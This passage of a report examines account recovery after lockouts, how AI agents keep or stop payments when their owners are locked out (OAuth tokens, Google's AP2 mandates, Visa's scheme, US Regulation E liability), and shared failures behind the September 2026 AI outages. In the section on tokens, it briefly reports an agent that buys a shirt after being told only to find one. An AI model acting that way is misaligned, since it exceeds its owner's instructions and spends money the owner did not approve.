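Phone companies face the same difficulty. In a SIM swap, an impostor persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to the impostor's SIM card, and then receives the victim's calls and texts. The company thinks it is helping a customer who has lost a phone. Because many services send recovery codes by text, one wrong decision by the company can give the impostor access to the victim's email, bank and social media accounts.

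The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, lost its account on X this way in January 2024, and the intruder posted a false announcement that moved the price of bitcoin. According to prosecutors, a man obtained the phone number by showing a forged identity card in a shop. Six months earlier, the Commission's staff were having trouble getting into the account, and X turned off its two-factor authentication, a protection against theft, at their request.

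Two months before that incident, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against SIM swaps. They require mobile operators to authenticate customers securely before moving a number, notify them of the request, and let them lock their accounts against such changes. These rules help only if the notice reaches the owner somewhere other than the number about to move.

### What NIST requires

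NIST's guidelines do not bind Meta, but they show what a careful procedure looks like. NIST recognises four main methods of recovery.

| Method | How it works | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | The owner receives a long code in advance and keeps it offline, for example on paper | The code works once, and the provider then issues a new one |
| Issued recovery code | The provider sends a short code to an address already set up for recovery | The code expires after 10 minutes by text or voice, 24 hours by email and 21 days by post within the contiguous United States |
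| Recovery contact | The provider sends the code to a trusted person, who passes it on | The provider may allow 24 more hours, and the owner must be able to review the list of contacts |
| Repeated identity proofing | The owner proves their identity again, as at sign-up | The provider must confirm that the result matches the original account |

For an account that can use two factors, NIST requires the owner to present two codes obtained by different methods, present one code and one remaining credential, or go through identity proofing again. One code is enough for an account with only one factor, which is what the Instagram victims had. But an issued code may go only to an address that the owner has already set up and confirmed, so this rule would have blocked the reset links that Meta sent to strangers.

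NIST also requires providers to notify the owner of every recovery and to support at least two addresses for these notices. Providers must send the notice to every non-postal address, and also to a postal address if the only non-postal one received the recovery code. Without the postal notice, an impostor who had taken over a victim's email would get both the code and the warning.

After a theft, however, the contact details on file may belong to the thief. The owners who complained to the attorneys general no longer had their own email address or phone number on their accounts. A provider that checks only current details would refuse such an owner and admit the thief. Providers therefore need to keep old addresses for some time, send notices to them, and let the owner use them to reverse the change.

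### The cost of a lenient rule and of a strict one

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 recovery requests, of which 99,000 are genuine and 1,000 come from impostors. A lenient rule that refuses 1 per cent of rightful users and admits 20 per cent of impostors would lock out 990 people and give away 200 accounts. A strict rule that refuses 15 per cent of rightful users and admits 1 per cent of impostors would lock out 14,850 people and give away 10 accounts.

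These rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any provider. Moving from the lenient rule to the strict one prevents 190 thefts and locks out another 13,860 rightful users, or about 73 for each theft prevented. The strict rule is justified only if a theft does more than 73 times as much harm as a lockout. That might be true of an account holding someone's life savings, if the owner can get other money in the meantime. It seems unlikely for an account that someone needs today to collect a prescription.

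The balance also depends on how many requests are fraudulent. If the share rises to 10 per cent, the strict rule locks out fewer than seven additional users for each theft it prevents. A provider therefore has good reason to tighten its checks when an attack method starts to circulate, as the one used against Meta did on Telegram, and to relax them later. A permanently strict rule keeps locking out rightful users between waves of attacks, and in the example almost 94 per cent of the people it turns away are genuine.

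Evidence on how often account recovery fails is scarce. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues classed only three of their 77 systems as backed by user studies. In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) followed 2,559 users of a two-factor system at the University of California, Irvine, for an academic year and found that 4.35 per cent of ordinary logins failed because the user did not complete the second step. Those users usually had the right phone and could try again, so recovery probably fails more often.

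### How other measures change the numbers

The next table adds one measure at a time to the example. The assumptions in the second column are also invented, and a provider would have to replace them with its own data.

| Procedure | Assumption | Rightful users locked out | Accounts stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rule | As above | 990 | 200 |
| Strict rule | As above | 14,850 | 10 |
| Lenient rule, with a three-day delay and notice to every old address | 70% of targeted owners see the notice and object in time | 990, and everyone else waits three days | 60 |
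| Strict rule, or a saved code | 40% of rightful users and 1% of impostors have a valid code | 8,910 | About 20 |
| Strict rule, then trusted contacts | Half of the owners named five contacts, and three must help | About 9,780 | About 11 |
| Strict rule, then proof in person | 60% of refused owners and 0.5% of refused impostors succeed at a counter | 5,940 | About 15 |
| Staged restoration | Lenient rule for low-risk functions, strict rule for the rest | 990, with another 13,860 restricted | 10, with another 190 impostors restricted |

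Delay and notice work only together, because the owner needs both a warning and time to act on it before the theft happens. They prevent 140 thefts but make 98,010 rightful users wait three days for their accounts, a total of almost 300,000 days without access. For an essential service, that wait can be worse than the thefts.

Backup codes help owners regain access and help keep attackers out, if owners save them. IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, gives the example of the discussion site Reddit, where an owner who has lost the password, the second-factor devices and the backup codes cannot recover the account.

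The security and reliability of account recovery through trusted contacts depend on how many contacts must agree. Suppose each of five contacts has a 60 per cent chance of being reachable and a 5 per cent chance of helping an impostor. If any one contact is enough, the owner succeeds 99 per cent of the time and an impostor 23 per cent. If three must agree, the owner's chance falls to 68 per cent and the impostor's to about 0.1 per cent. The calculation is optimistic in treating the contacts as independent, since friends who fall out with someone often do so together.

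*Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo* (Mishra, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) points out that Apple's scheme requires one contact out of up to five, and that people struggle to remember whom they chose. Apollo instead gives every contact a piece of data, but only some pieces are real, so an attacker does not know whom to approach. The owner's new phone collects the pieces as the owner gets back in touch with people. In one example, an owner with 150 contacts, 20 of them trusted, recovers after about 10 reconnections if they remember everyone they chose, and after about 71 if they remember nobody. Apollo might help someone recover an old photo archive, but it is much too slow for someone who needs money within days.

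In-person identity checks are harder to abuse in bulk because an impostor must travel to a counter and risk arrest. Forged papers can still get through, as the Securities and Exchange Commission's case showed. Remote checks are cheaper and weaker. The Decoder cites a report that AI-generated video fooled Meta's automated selfie check. *Recommended Account Recovery Practices for FIDO Relying Parties* (2019), from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, advises providers to recheck identity at least as strictly as they did at sign-up.

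**Staged restoration** gives a recovering user low-risk functions first and high-risk ones after further checks or a delay. It does best in the table because the provider can apply different rules to different functions. In the example, the lenient check opens the low-risk functions and the strict check opens the rest, such as adding a payee. The provider can also delay only the high-risk functions, so that the notice has time to reach the owner while the rent still gets paid.

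The result depends on correctly identifying which functions are low-risk. Resetting the password and adding an email address are high-risk because they let an impostor shut out the owner. Access to old private messages is also high-risk, as in any suspected break-in. NIST's rules cover who gets back into an account, but little of what that person may do in the first few days. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found the same gap in research on financial systems, which covers the state of an account after recovery unevenly.

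### Whom each measure fails

A homeless person may lose a phone and a paper recovery code in the same theft, and may have no postal address for a replacement. A three-day delay is hardest on someone with no spare cash. Proving identity in person could help if a nearby office accepts people without an appointment, but people often lose their identity papers along with the phone.

Safeguards against a distant thief can work against someone leaving an abusive partner. The partner may know the security answers, hold an old phone that still receives notices, and be the recovery contact. Notifying every old address then alerts the partner that the victim is trying to regain control, and the delay gives the partner time to object. A provider could let the victim remove an address without notifying it, but a thief would want the same option. For these requests, the provider needs a trained person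 who can consider evidence that no automatic rule covers, such as a letter from a shelter, and who can freeze changes by either side while payments continue. Restoring access in stages also needs care, because a function that poses little risk with a distant thief, such as seeing recent transactions, can show the partner where the victim now lives.

People without identity documents cannot recover an account through an identity check. NIST requires accounts opened without identity proofing to use recovery codes or contacts, so owners can recover them only while they still have one of these. The FIDO Alliance also mentions trusted referees, who vouch for an applicant's identity. A caseworker, doctor or community organisation could do this, but the provider would have to decide which referees to trust and how to detect any who sell approvals. The problem is worse for people who lose an identity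 wallet, which holds official documents on a phone, because it may contain the proof that another provider requires for account recovery.

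## What an agent may keep paying when its owner is locked out

Account recovery can take days, and an AI agent with permission to pay does not need its owner's password. It may therefore keep spending from a bank account whose balance the owner cannot see. But if the company that runs the agent closes the owner's account there, the agent stops, and so do any rent or bill payments it was making.

### How a token outlives the login

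Many online services let software act for a user through OAuth, a standard for delegating access without sharing a password. The owner signs in once and approves what the agent may do. The service then gives the agent an access token to use in place of the password. This token usually lasts minutes or hours, but many services also issue a second token, which the agent can exchange for new access tokens for weeks or months without involving the owner.

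Losing a phone does not cancel either token if the agent runs on its provider's servers. Some services cancel tokens when the owner changes the password, but a locked-out owner cannot change it.

A token can also permit more than the owner wants. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, using access the user approved weeks earlier. The shop receives a valid token but not the instruction, which stays with the agent's provider. A locked-out owner has the same problem, because a shop can tell from a valid token that somebody once approved access, but not whether the owner can still withdraw it.

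What an agent can keep paying depends on which account the owner has lost. If the owner loses the login to the agent, the agent continues to follow its old instructions, but the owner cannot give it new ones. If the agent's provider closes the account, as OpenAI did by mistake in June, the agent can no longer act. If the bank blocks the payment account, the agent keeps placing orders, but every payment fails.

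### How Google's protocol records permission

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to give shops and banks better evidence than a bare token. It donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's group developing the payment standards.

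AP2 records permission in mandates. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has one procedure for an owner who approves each purchase and another for an owner who is absent. The absent-owner procedure matters most in a lockout.

1. The owner describes a task, and the agent drafts two "open" mandates. One covers what it may buy and where, and the other covers what it may pay.
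2. A "trusted surface" shows the drafts to the owner, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. This screen must run ordinary code and no language model, so the agent cannot change what the owner sees.
3. The owner's key signs the mandates. Alternatively, the agent's provider signs them with its own key, if the shops and wallets trust that provider. Each mandate names the agent's key, so that no other software can use it.
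4. The owner leaves. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, the shop signs the order and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that order.
5. The owner's wallet, or whichever company holds the payment details, checks the signatures and limits before it releases a payment. The shop checks the order against its own mandate. Signed receipts then go back to the agent.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a mandate to set narrow limits on the payee, payment method, size of each payment, total budget, dates and number of repeats. Its worked example lets an agent spend up to $200 at one shop on one model of gold trainers, and the mandate expires after an hour. The end date is optional, but the specification recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task.

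A rent mandate could name the landlord as the only payee, fix the amount and allow 12 monthly payments. However, the first version of AP2 supports cards, and bank transfers are still on its roadmap. Its rule against double spending also stops an agent from presenting another open mandate until the last one is rejected. That rule suits one-time purchases better than monthly rent, and the documentation does not explain how to combine it with recurring payments.

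The documentation defines no procedure for revoking a mandate. It recommends that the agent notify the owner and offer a way to manage active mandates, but an owner who cannot open the agent cannot use those controls. It leaves others to design a way to manage mandates through a separate wallet. None of the checks in step 5 tests whether the owner still has access, so an unexpired mandate remains valid. The owner can wait for the mandate to expire, or ask the wallet or bank to block the card, which also stops every other payment on the card.

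Keeping a payment going is easier while the same agent is running, but the shop can still require the owner to confirm the order, or the bank can require an extra check. A locked-out owner can't complete either step. If the agent's provider closes the account, a valid mandate becomes useless because only that agent holds the matching key, and Version 0.2 has no procedure for passing the mandate to another agent.

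AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit. A new limit could require the wallet to check a list of cancelled mandates before each payment, and the owner's bank could add an entry after a phone call. But under AP2, wallets and shops must reject any limit they do not recognise. Until they all supported the new one, it could block rent payments as well as unwanted purchases.

### The same questions for Visa's scheme

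Visa relies more on the company that runs the agent. *The Next AI Frontier*, a guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes "agent credentials" that both the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank can verify. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, Visa requires the agent's provider to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. The scheme has processed agents' payments since December 2025, according to *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper hosted by GLEIF, the foundation that oversees identity codes for companies.

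| | AP2 | Visa |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the limits | The wallet and the shop, against signed mandates | The agent's provider, under Visa's rules |
| How to stop a payment without logging in | Wait for the mandate to expire, or have the card blocked | Ask the bank to block the agent's credential or the card |
| How to keep a payment going without logging in | Leave the mandate running, as long as the same agent works and nobody asks for confirmation | Leave the instruction running, as long as the provider runs the agent and the bank accepts its credential |

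Banks can usually switch off the card token in a lost phone without cancelling the plastic card. If they can do the same with an agent's credential, the owner could stop the agent's payments with one phone call and still buy food with the card. The caller would still have to prove who they are without using the agent's login.

The bank may not know which payments to stop, though. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. AP2's mandates could show the bank what was authorised, since the wallet or card network may hold a copy. However, Luitel points out that AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later.

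### Where the stop control belongs

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund, divides an agent's payment into three layers. In the first, the AI interprets what the user wants and plans how to get it. In the second, fixed rules determine whether the payment may go ahead, and in the third, the money moves. The note calls for confining the AI to the first layer because language models can give different answers to the same request, while a settled payment is final.

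Their note is about the design of payment systems, but its division into layers also shows that a stop control would be most useful in the second layer. If the only control is in the first layer, the chat app, an owner who loses the app loses the control too. By the third layer the money has gone, and the owner needs a refund. The second layer belongs to a bank or wallet, which can have a phone line or a counter as well as an app.

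The GLEIF paper argues that existing law can assign responsibility for what agents do, and that proving who delegated what is harder. It predicts that agents will work in groups on short tasks, so the people responsible for them will often have to revoke credentials, even "on the fly". It proposes an Agent Mandate Credential, which would let an agent prove whom it acts for and within what limits.

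When one employee of a company is locked out, another can revoke the agent's authority. A private person often has nobody who can do this. A bank could let customers name someone who may pause an agent's payments but cannot make or change them.

A control that lets people stop an agent's payments by phone needs limits, because otherwise a former partner could cancel someone's rent with one call and get them evicted. A caller with weak proof of identity should be able to pause optional spending, such as shopping or investments, but cancelling payments for rent or medicine should require strong proof.

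### Who bears the loss in the United States

Telling the bank also affects who pays for an agent's mistakes. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover debit cards and most electronic payments from consumer accounts. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for retail banks, sets out the caps on a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. A consumer who reports a transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50, and one who reports it within 60 days loses at most $500. After 60 days there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

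The dispute concerns an exception for transfers made by someone the consumer gave the "access device" to. According to NAPSA's training slides, *Fraud in Banking System* (2025), these transfers do not count as unauthorised, even if the person exceeded their authority. The definition of an access device in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, includes cards, PINs and any other means of starting a transfer. The exception ends once the consumer notifies the bank that the person no longer has permission.

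Goodwin considers it largely settled that users who hand credentials to a third party, human or AI, are liable for the transfers it makes unless they have notified the bank or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes but is less certain of the law. It asks whether connecting an agent counts as handing over an access device, and what happens if somebody hijacks the agent. It does not expect the law to change soon and suggests that the industry consider its own rules, like the card networks' existing rules that waive cardholders' liability. Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw, notes in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that banks also face a risk, because Regulation E makes them liable for "errors", including incorrect transfers, which might cover an agent's mistake.

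A consumer can argue that the exception does not cover an agent, because it refers to a "person", which in Regulation E includes a company but not software. A bank can reply that the consumer gave the credentials to the company that runs the agent, but that reply is weaker if the agent runs on the consumer's own computer.

Banks have begun to act without waiting for a court. Wells Fargo is telling customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). Other large banks are trying to keep agents out of customer accounts, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation. In December, PYMNTS reported that California is examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers (*California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent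 Losses on Customers*, 2026). A bank's terms cannot remove protection that the Act gives, because consumers cannot waive their rights under it. But if the exception covers agents, the Act does not protect customers from these losses in the first place.

On the consumer side, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income clients, told members of a congressional committee in August that consumer protection law applies whatever technology a company uses. It urged them to reject industry requests for exemptions and to monitor agents closely. If that is right, AI is not outside the law, but the exception could still apply. To rule it out, consumers need a court or regulator to decide that connecting an agent is not the same as lending someone a card, or Congress to change the Act.

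Protection also depends on how the agent pays. With a credit card, the consumer can dispute charges for goods that were not delivered as agreed, and Goodwin expects the merchant to bear most of those losses. The National Consumer Law Center's *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025) points out that Regulation E does not cover bank wires. An agent that chooses the cheapest way to pay might therefore get weaker protection, and the owner might learn this only after something goes wrong.

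A bill before the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would define a "custodial user agent" as one whose authority is limited, documented and revocable. Luitel notes that the bill would also generally require such agents to keep real-time records. The power to revoke an agent's authority will be of little use to a locked-out owner unless it also works outside the agent's app.

For now, a locked-out American has good reason to phone the bank, name the agent, withdraw its permission and note the time of the call. Withdrawing permission for everything can also stop rent payments, so the caller should list any payments that should continue. Regulation E separately lets consumers stop a regular preauthorised payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due, so notice given on a Friday is too late for a payment due on Monday.

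### Locked out on Friday, with rent due on Monday

Suppose a tenant loses her phone, which holds her only passkey, on a Friday evening. Her account holds $1,600, and her agent has four standing instructions. It pays $1,200 in rent to the same landlord every month, next due on Monday. It refills a prescription on Tuesday for $15. It orders groceries every Wednesday, usually for about $80, with a limit of $400. It may buy shares whenever the price looks good, with no total limit.

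If the agent carries on as normal, it might buy $500 of shares on Monday morning, leaving $1,100, and the rent payment would then fail. She could not see this coming or prevent it. If the agent stops everything, she keeps the $500, but her rent goes unpaid and she gets no food delivery or medicine. Freezing whole accounts has harmed people before. The National Consumer Law Center cites a 2022 order requiring Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people for improperly freezing or closing accounts, largely because of an automated fraud filter.

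The agent should stop a payment when *q*, the chance that the owner would cancel it if she could, exceeds *H* / (*H* + *L*), the threshold used earlier for refusing a login. Here *H* is the harm from wrongly stopping the payment and *L* is the harm from wrongly letting it through. The values used for both are invented.

| Instruction | *H* | *L* | Stop if *q* is above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
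| Rent to the usual landlord | $100 | $1,200 | 8% | Continue |
| Groceries, up to $400 | $60 | $400 | 13% | Shrink to the usual $80 |
| Groceries, up to $80 | $60 | $80 | 43% | Continue for two weeks |
| Medicine refill | $500 | $15 | 97% | Continue |
| Shares, a $500 purchase | $10 | $500 | 2% | Stop |

After a year of identical rent payments, the chance that the owner wants to cancel this one is probably below the 8 per cent threshold, though it would be much higher if she had just given notice to leave. Reducing the grocery limit to $80 raises the threshold for groceries from 13 to 43 per cent, and she still gets the food she normally buys. Counting the whole share purchase as lost is pessimistic, but the threshold would still be just 9 per cent if she lost only $100 of it. She might well want to cancel a purchase she cannot monitor, particularly one that could make the rent payment bounce.

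The bank or wallet can also set aside money for the payments that continue. Rent, one grocery order and the refill come to $1,295, leaving $305 that cannot be spent under any other instruction without her approval.

Under standing instructions, an agent should continue a payment if the payee and amount are familiar and missing it would cause serious harm within days. If the payment is essential but its amount isn't fixed, the agent should cap it at the usual level. It should stop any payment that is open-ended, optional or new. As with Meta's address check, ordinary code should apply this rule, not the language model. The owner could approve the classification when signing the mandate, and the bank or wallet could enforce it.

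What the agent may keep paying can depend on why its owner is locked out. A thief who has the phone and can unlock it may have edited the agent's instructions before the owner reported the loss, so the bank should go back to the instructions from several days earlier and refuse new payees. If the owner is in hospital, groceries will spoil on the doorstep and her old prescription may be wrong, so the pharmacist should check before dispensing it. If an abusive partner has taken over her account, even the usual grocery delivery may be going to the wrong person.

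If the provider has closed her agent's account, this rule cannot help because the agent can no longer carry it out. A standing order at the bank is therefore a safer way to pay rent. The Consumer Bankers Association distinguishes automatic payments, which follow a fixed rule, from agents, which make choices. Paying the same landlord the same sum every month requires no choice, so using an agent adds a way for the payment to fail and has little benefit. She can buy groceries with a physical card, which some shops accept even offline.

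Continued payments also need an end date. If nobody has heard from her after two rent payments, someone should try to reach her by post or through a contact she has named, because she may be seriously ill or dead. When she recovers the account, access would return in stages. She would first see what the agent paid in her absence, and the agent would resume buying shares only after she signed a new mandate with a spending limit.

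## Shared points of failure and the AI outages of September 2026

Someone who worries that an AI agent may stop working could keep a second agent from another company. This helps only if the two agents fail at different times. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had errors at the same time.

The table lists events in order, in UTC, which is seven hours ahead of California. It uses Pulsetic's third-party copies of the companies' status updates, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) for Anthropic and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) for OpenAI. The remaining times come from WIRED, which also had a statement from OpenAI's spokesperson.

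| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Anthropic starts to report errors on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its phone apps and on the social network X |
| 13:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | A routing error starts to keep some users out of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 14:58 | OpenAI posts its first notice |
| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error, according to its spokesperson |
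| 15:25 | Only two Claude models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, still have errors |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 17:05 | Grok's owner marks its incident as resolved |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and counted 93 minutes in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems. That count treats ChatGPT as failing until Claude recovered. If ChatGPT's problems ended with the routing error, the overlap was 34 minutes. The longer figure is probably more accurate, because OpenAI's status page recorded a second period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). In both cases, some users could still get through. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping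 Service Outages* notes that Google's service history had no matching entry.

Most people could resume work after the outage, but OpenAI warned that some users who control Codex from a phone might need to pair the phone again. Any who did had lost phone access and had to restore it themselves.

### Whether Claude and Grok shared a cause

SpaceXAI, the company that runs Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that the company also apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic attributed Claude's errors to an "infrastructure issue", and nobody has established a common cause.

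Anthropic may be one of those partners, because it rents computing capacity in Memphis, but it has not said whether the outage there affected Claude. In May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and a second site, Colossus II, according to SpaceX's share sale filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic also has large agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has not published which Claude models run where.

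A fault in Memphis probably hit both Claude and Grok, though only the companies can confirm it. The timing is also evidence for this. Claude and Grok failed seven minutes apart, and ChatGPT followed 80 minutes after Claude. If each service had 12 serious outages a year, at random moments within 2,000 American office hours, two unconnected services would start to fail within ten minutes of each other about once in 40 years, and within 80 minutes about once in five years. The figure of 12 is invented, but coincidence is a far better explanation for ChatGPT's outage than for the other two.

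Some users on X suggested that people shut out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. OpenAI did not mention such a rush in its explanation. The idea is still plausible in general, because a backup with enough capacity for its usual customers may not have enough for everyone else's, so two services can fail together without sharing any equipment.

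### Why outsiders cannot trace a shared supplier

Company status pages list what is failing and sometimes give a technical cause, but they seldom name the supplier behind the fault. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) attributes a December outage to a network routing mistake that dropped traffic to its servers, but does not identify whose network it was. OpenAI's accounts of its July outages refer only to "an infrastructure provider". Even if another company had published an equally frank account of an outage on the same day, a reader could not tell whether the two companies shared a supplier.

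ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud outages on 3 September, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were normal. A broad failure at any of them is therefore unlikely, but a smaller supplier, a private network link or a fault that affected only a few large customers could still have caused the AI outages.

Contracts also cannot show which data centres a service was using, because a provider can move work between them within hours. Anthropic's deal shows only that Claude could have depended on Memphis that morning. The companies themselves may not know everything they both depend on. OpenAI knows which suppliers it uses, but not necessarily which of them Anthropic also uses, or which smaller firms those suppliers rely on.

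Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot judge the risk of a repeat without this information. But a full public list of suppliers would also help attackers choose a target. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the lists in confidence and telling each company only which suppliers its main service and its backup share.

### How maintenance stopped ChatGPT in July

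OpenAI's write-ups of its earlier outages describe how a fault spread. According to OpenAI (2026), the outage of 23 July began during routine maintenance at a supplier, when the supplier's maintenance system extended the work to network devices it should have left alone and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. Requests between OpenAI's services failed or timed out. Engineers began moving traffic to other regions after about an hour, and the supplier had undone the change after about three and a half hours.

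Then the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, in which somebody floods a service with requests until it fails, started dropping traffic in more regions. OpenAI does not explain what triggered them, though legitimate traffic that returns all at once can look like an attack. Engineers had to get the supplier to lift the protection, and the last services recovered 6 hours and 42 minutes after the outage began. Apple's fraud controls probably made a similar error when they locked out Buttfield-Addison, but in this outage one automatic decision affected many customers at once.

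Two days later, OpenAI rolled out a configuration, a set of instructions for routing requests, that was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use. The service could no longer fetch users' data, so people could not log in, and conversations and image generation also failed. Engineers restored the old configuration after 51 minutes. Their attempt to block the faulty one failed because of a separate bug, and 94 minutes later an automated system installed it again (OpenAI, 2026). The second failure lasted 34 minutes. A backup that received its configuration from the same system could have broken in the same way, however many spare servers it had.

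An outage on 21 July was milder because it affected only new logins. A supplier carried out unintended maintenance on a database behind OpenAI's login service, then restarted it twice. OpenAI (2026) reports that people already signed in could keep using ChatGPT and that the AI models were not directly affected. Anyone who had just signed out or bought a new phone had to wait. OpenAI has since made new logins less dependent on that database.

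A fault on 2 June shows why two products from one company make poor backups for each other. A configuration change caused an internal service to repeatedly open new connections to a component that several products shared. According to OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT users had trouble logging in, requests from other companies' software ran slowly, and Codex rejected users with an incorrect message that they had made too many requests. A Codex user who believed that message would have waited for a limit to reset, although the fault was OpenAI's.

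The three July outages lasted 8 hours and 39 minutes in total. A service with 99.9 per cent uptime can be down for 8 hours and 46 minutes in a year, so OpenAI used almost all of that allowance in five days. This comparison overstates the downtime, because it counts an hour of trouble for some users as an hour of failure for everyone.

### When identity and payment fail together

On the morning of 26 April 2025, a power failure in Ukraine stopped Diia, the state's identity app, along with banking operations at Oschadbank and Raiffeisen Bank, deliveries by Nova Post, and contactless payment through Apple Pay and Google Pay. All of them depended on De Novo, a cloud company, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Most online services restored in Ukraine after data center outage*.

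De Novo had two backup power sources, batteries and diesel generators, but both depended on one automatic switch. The switch malfunctioned during routine maintenance, and the building lost power for 14 minutes. Customers waited much longer, because computers that lose power suddenly need time to restart and their operators have to check the data. De Novo's chief executive said the company had restored its cloud customers and the equipment it houses for others by 11 a.m.

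In Ukraine, Diia and Google Pay were also separate services run by different organisations. Someone who had left their wallet at home because their phone held both a passport and a bank card could have lost the use of both, whereas cash and a paper passport did not depend on De Novo.

South Korea lost far more in a fire on 26 September 2025 at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computers for much of the central government. The fire began in a lithium-ion battery while workers were moving batteries away from the servers. It directly hit 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from overheating.

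The disruption affected mobile identity cards and the post office's banking service, and airports asked passengers to bring physical identity cards. Postal banking returned after about two days, but some other services were out for weeks. G-Drive, an online storage service for civil servants' files, lost 858 terabytes of data because it had no copy elsewhere.

The interior ministry first put the number of affected systems at 647. Almost two weeks later it raised the figure to 709, after recovering the management system that held the full list. Like many of the locked-out users in earlier cases, the officials in charge of the repair had stored information they needed for recovery in a system that failed.

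None of these cases shows what happens when an AI agent depends on a failed data centre. The press reports of 3 September mainly covered office work and coding. *Diia.AI*, which issues certificates from a typed request, did not exist when De Novo lost power. But an agent that logs in through a state app and pays through a bank would have needed both that morning, so it would have stopped even if its own AI model had been working.

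### What a backup is worth

A request to an agent passes through at least five links: the phone's connection, the login, the AI model, the payment system and the organisation that provides the service. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five are working about 99.5 per cent of the time (0.999⁵). At least one is down for the remaining 0.5 per cent, or about 44 hours a year.

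A fallback channel that works 99 per cent of the time is less reliable than any of the five links. But if it is fully independent, the user has no access only when both routes fail, which is 1 per cent of those 44 hours, or 26 minutes a year.

If one failure in ten also takes out the fallback, the user has neither the main service nor the fallback for about 4.4 of the 44 hours. During the rest of the 44 hours the fallback fails 1 per cent of the time, which adds 24 minutes. In total, the user is without both for nearly 5 hours a year, about 11 times as long as with a fully independent fallback.

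Reliability engineers write the shared fraction as β. If *D* is the yearly downtime of the main route and *u* is the chance that the fallback is down for an unrelated reason, the yearly time without either route is *D* × (β + (1 − β) × *u*). The next table uses this formula to compare possible improvements.

| Arrangement | Time without any route in a year |
|---|---|
| No fallback | 43.7 hours |
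| Fallback up 99% of the time, no shared failures | 26 minutes |
| Fallback up 99% of the time, one failure in ten shared | 4.8 hours |
| Fallback up 99.9% of the time, one failure in ten shared | 4.4 hours |
| Fallback up 99% of the time, one failure in twenty shared | 2.6 hours |

Halving the shared failures saves more than two hours, while making the fallback ten times more reliable saves 21 minutes. A provider that can fund only one improvement should therefore look first for what the two routes have in common, rather than buy a better fallback that runs in the same building as the main service.

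One in ten is only an example, and nobody outside the companies can calculate the real fraction for Claude and Grok. An average also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. Forty-four hours of downtime a year could mean seven minutes a day, which is a nuisance, or almost two days without money or medicine. Bank regulators therefore limit how long a single disruption may last.

Sharing has the opposite effect among the five links themselves. If all five ran in one building and failed only when that building did, the request would fail for about 9 hours a year instead of 44. Putting everything with one good supplier can therefore reduce downtime in an ordinary year. But a rare major outage is worse because it stops every service at once, so the fallback has to be somewhere else.

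### What independence must cover

Two routes with different names, apps and owners can still meet at any of five points.

| Shared part | Failure that exposed it | What a separate fallback needs |
|---|---|---|
| Login | OpenAI's database restarts on 21 July stopped new logins to three products | A credential that another organisation checks, or no login at all, as with cash |
| Network | A supplier removed OpenAI's routes on 23 July | A connection that does not run through the same supplier |
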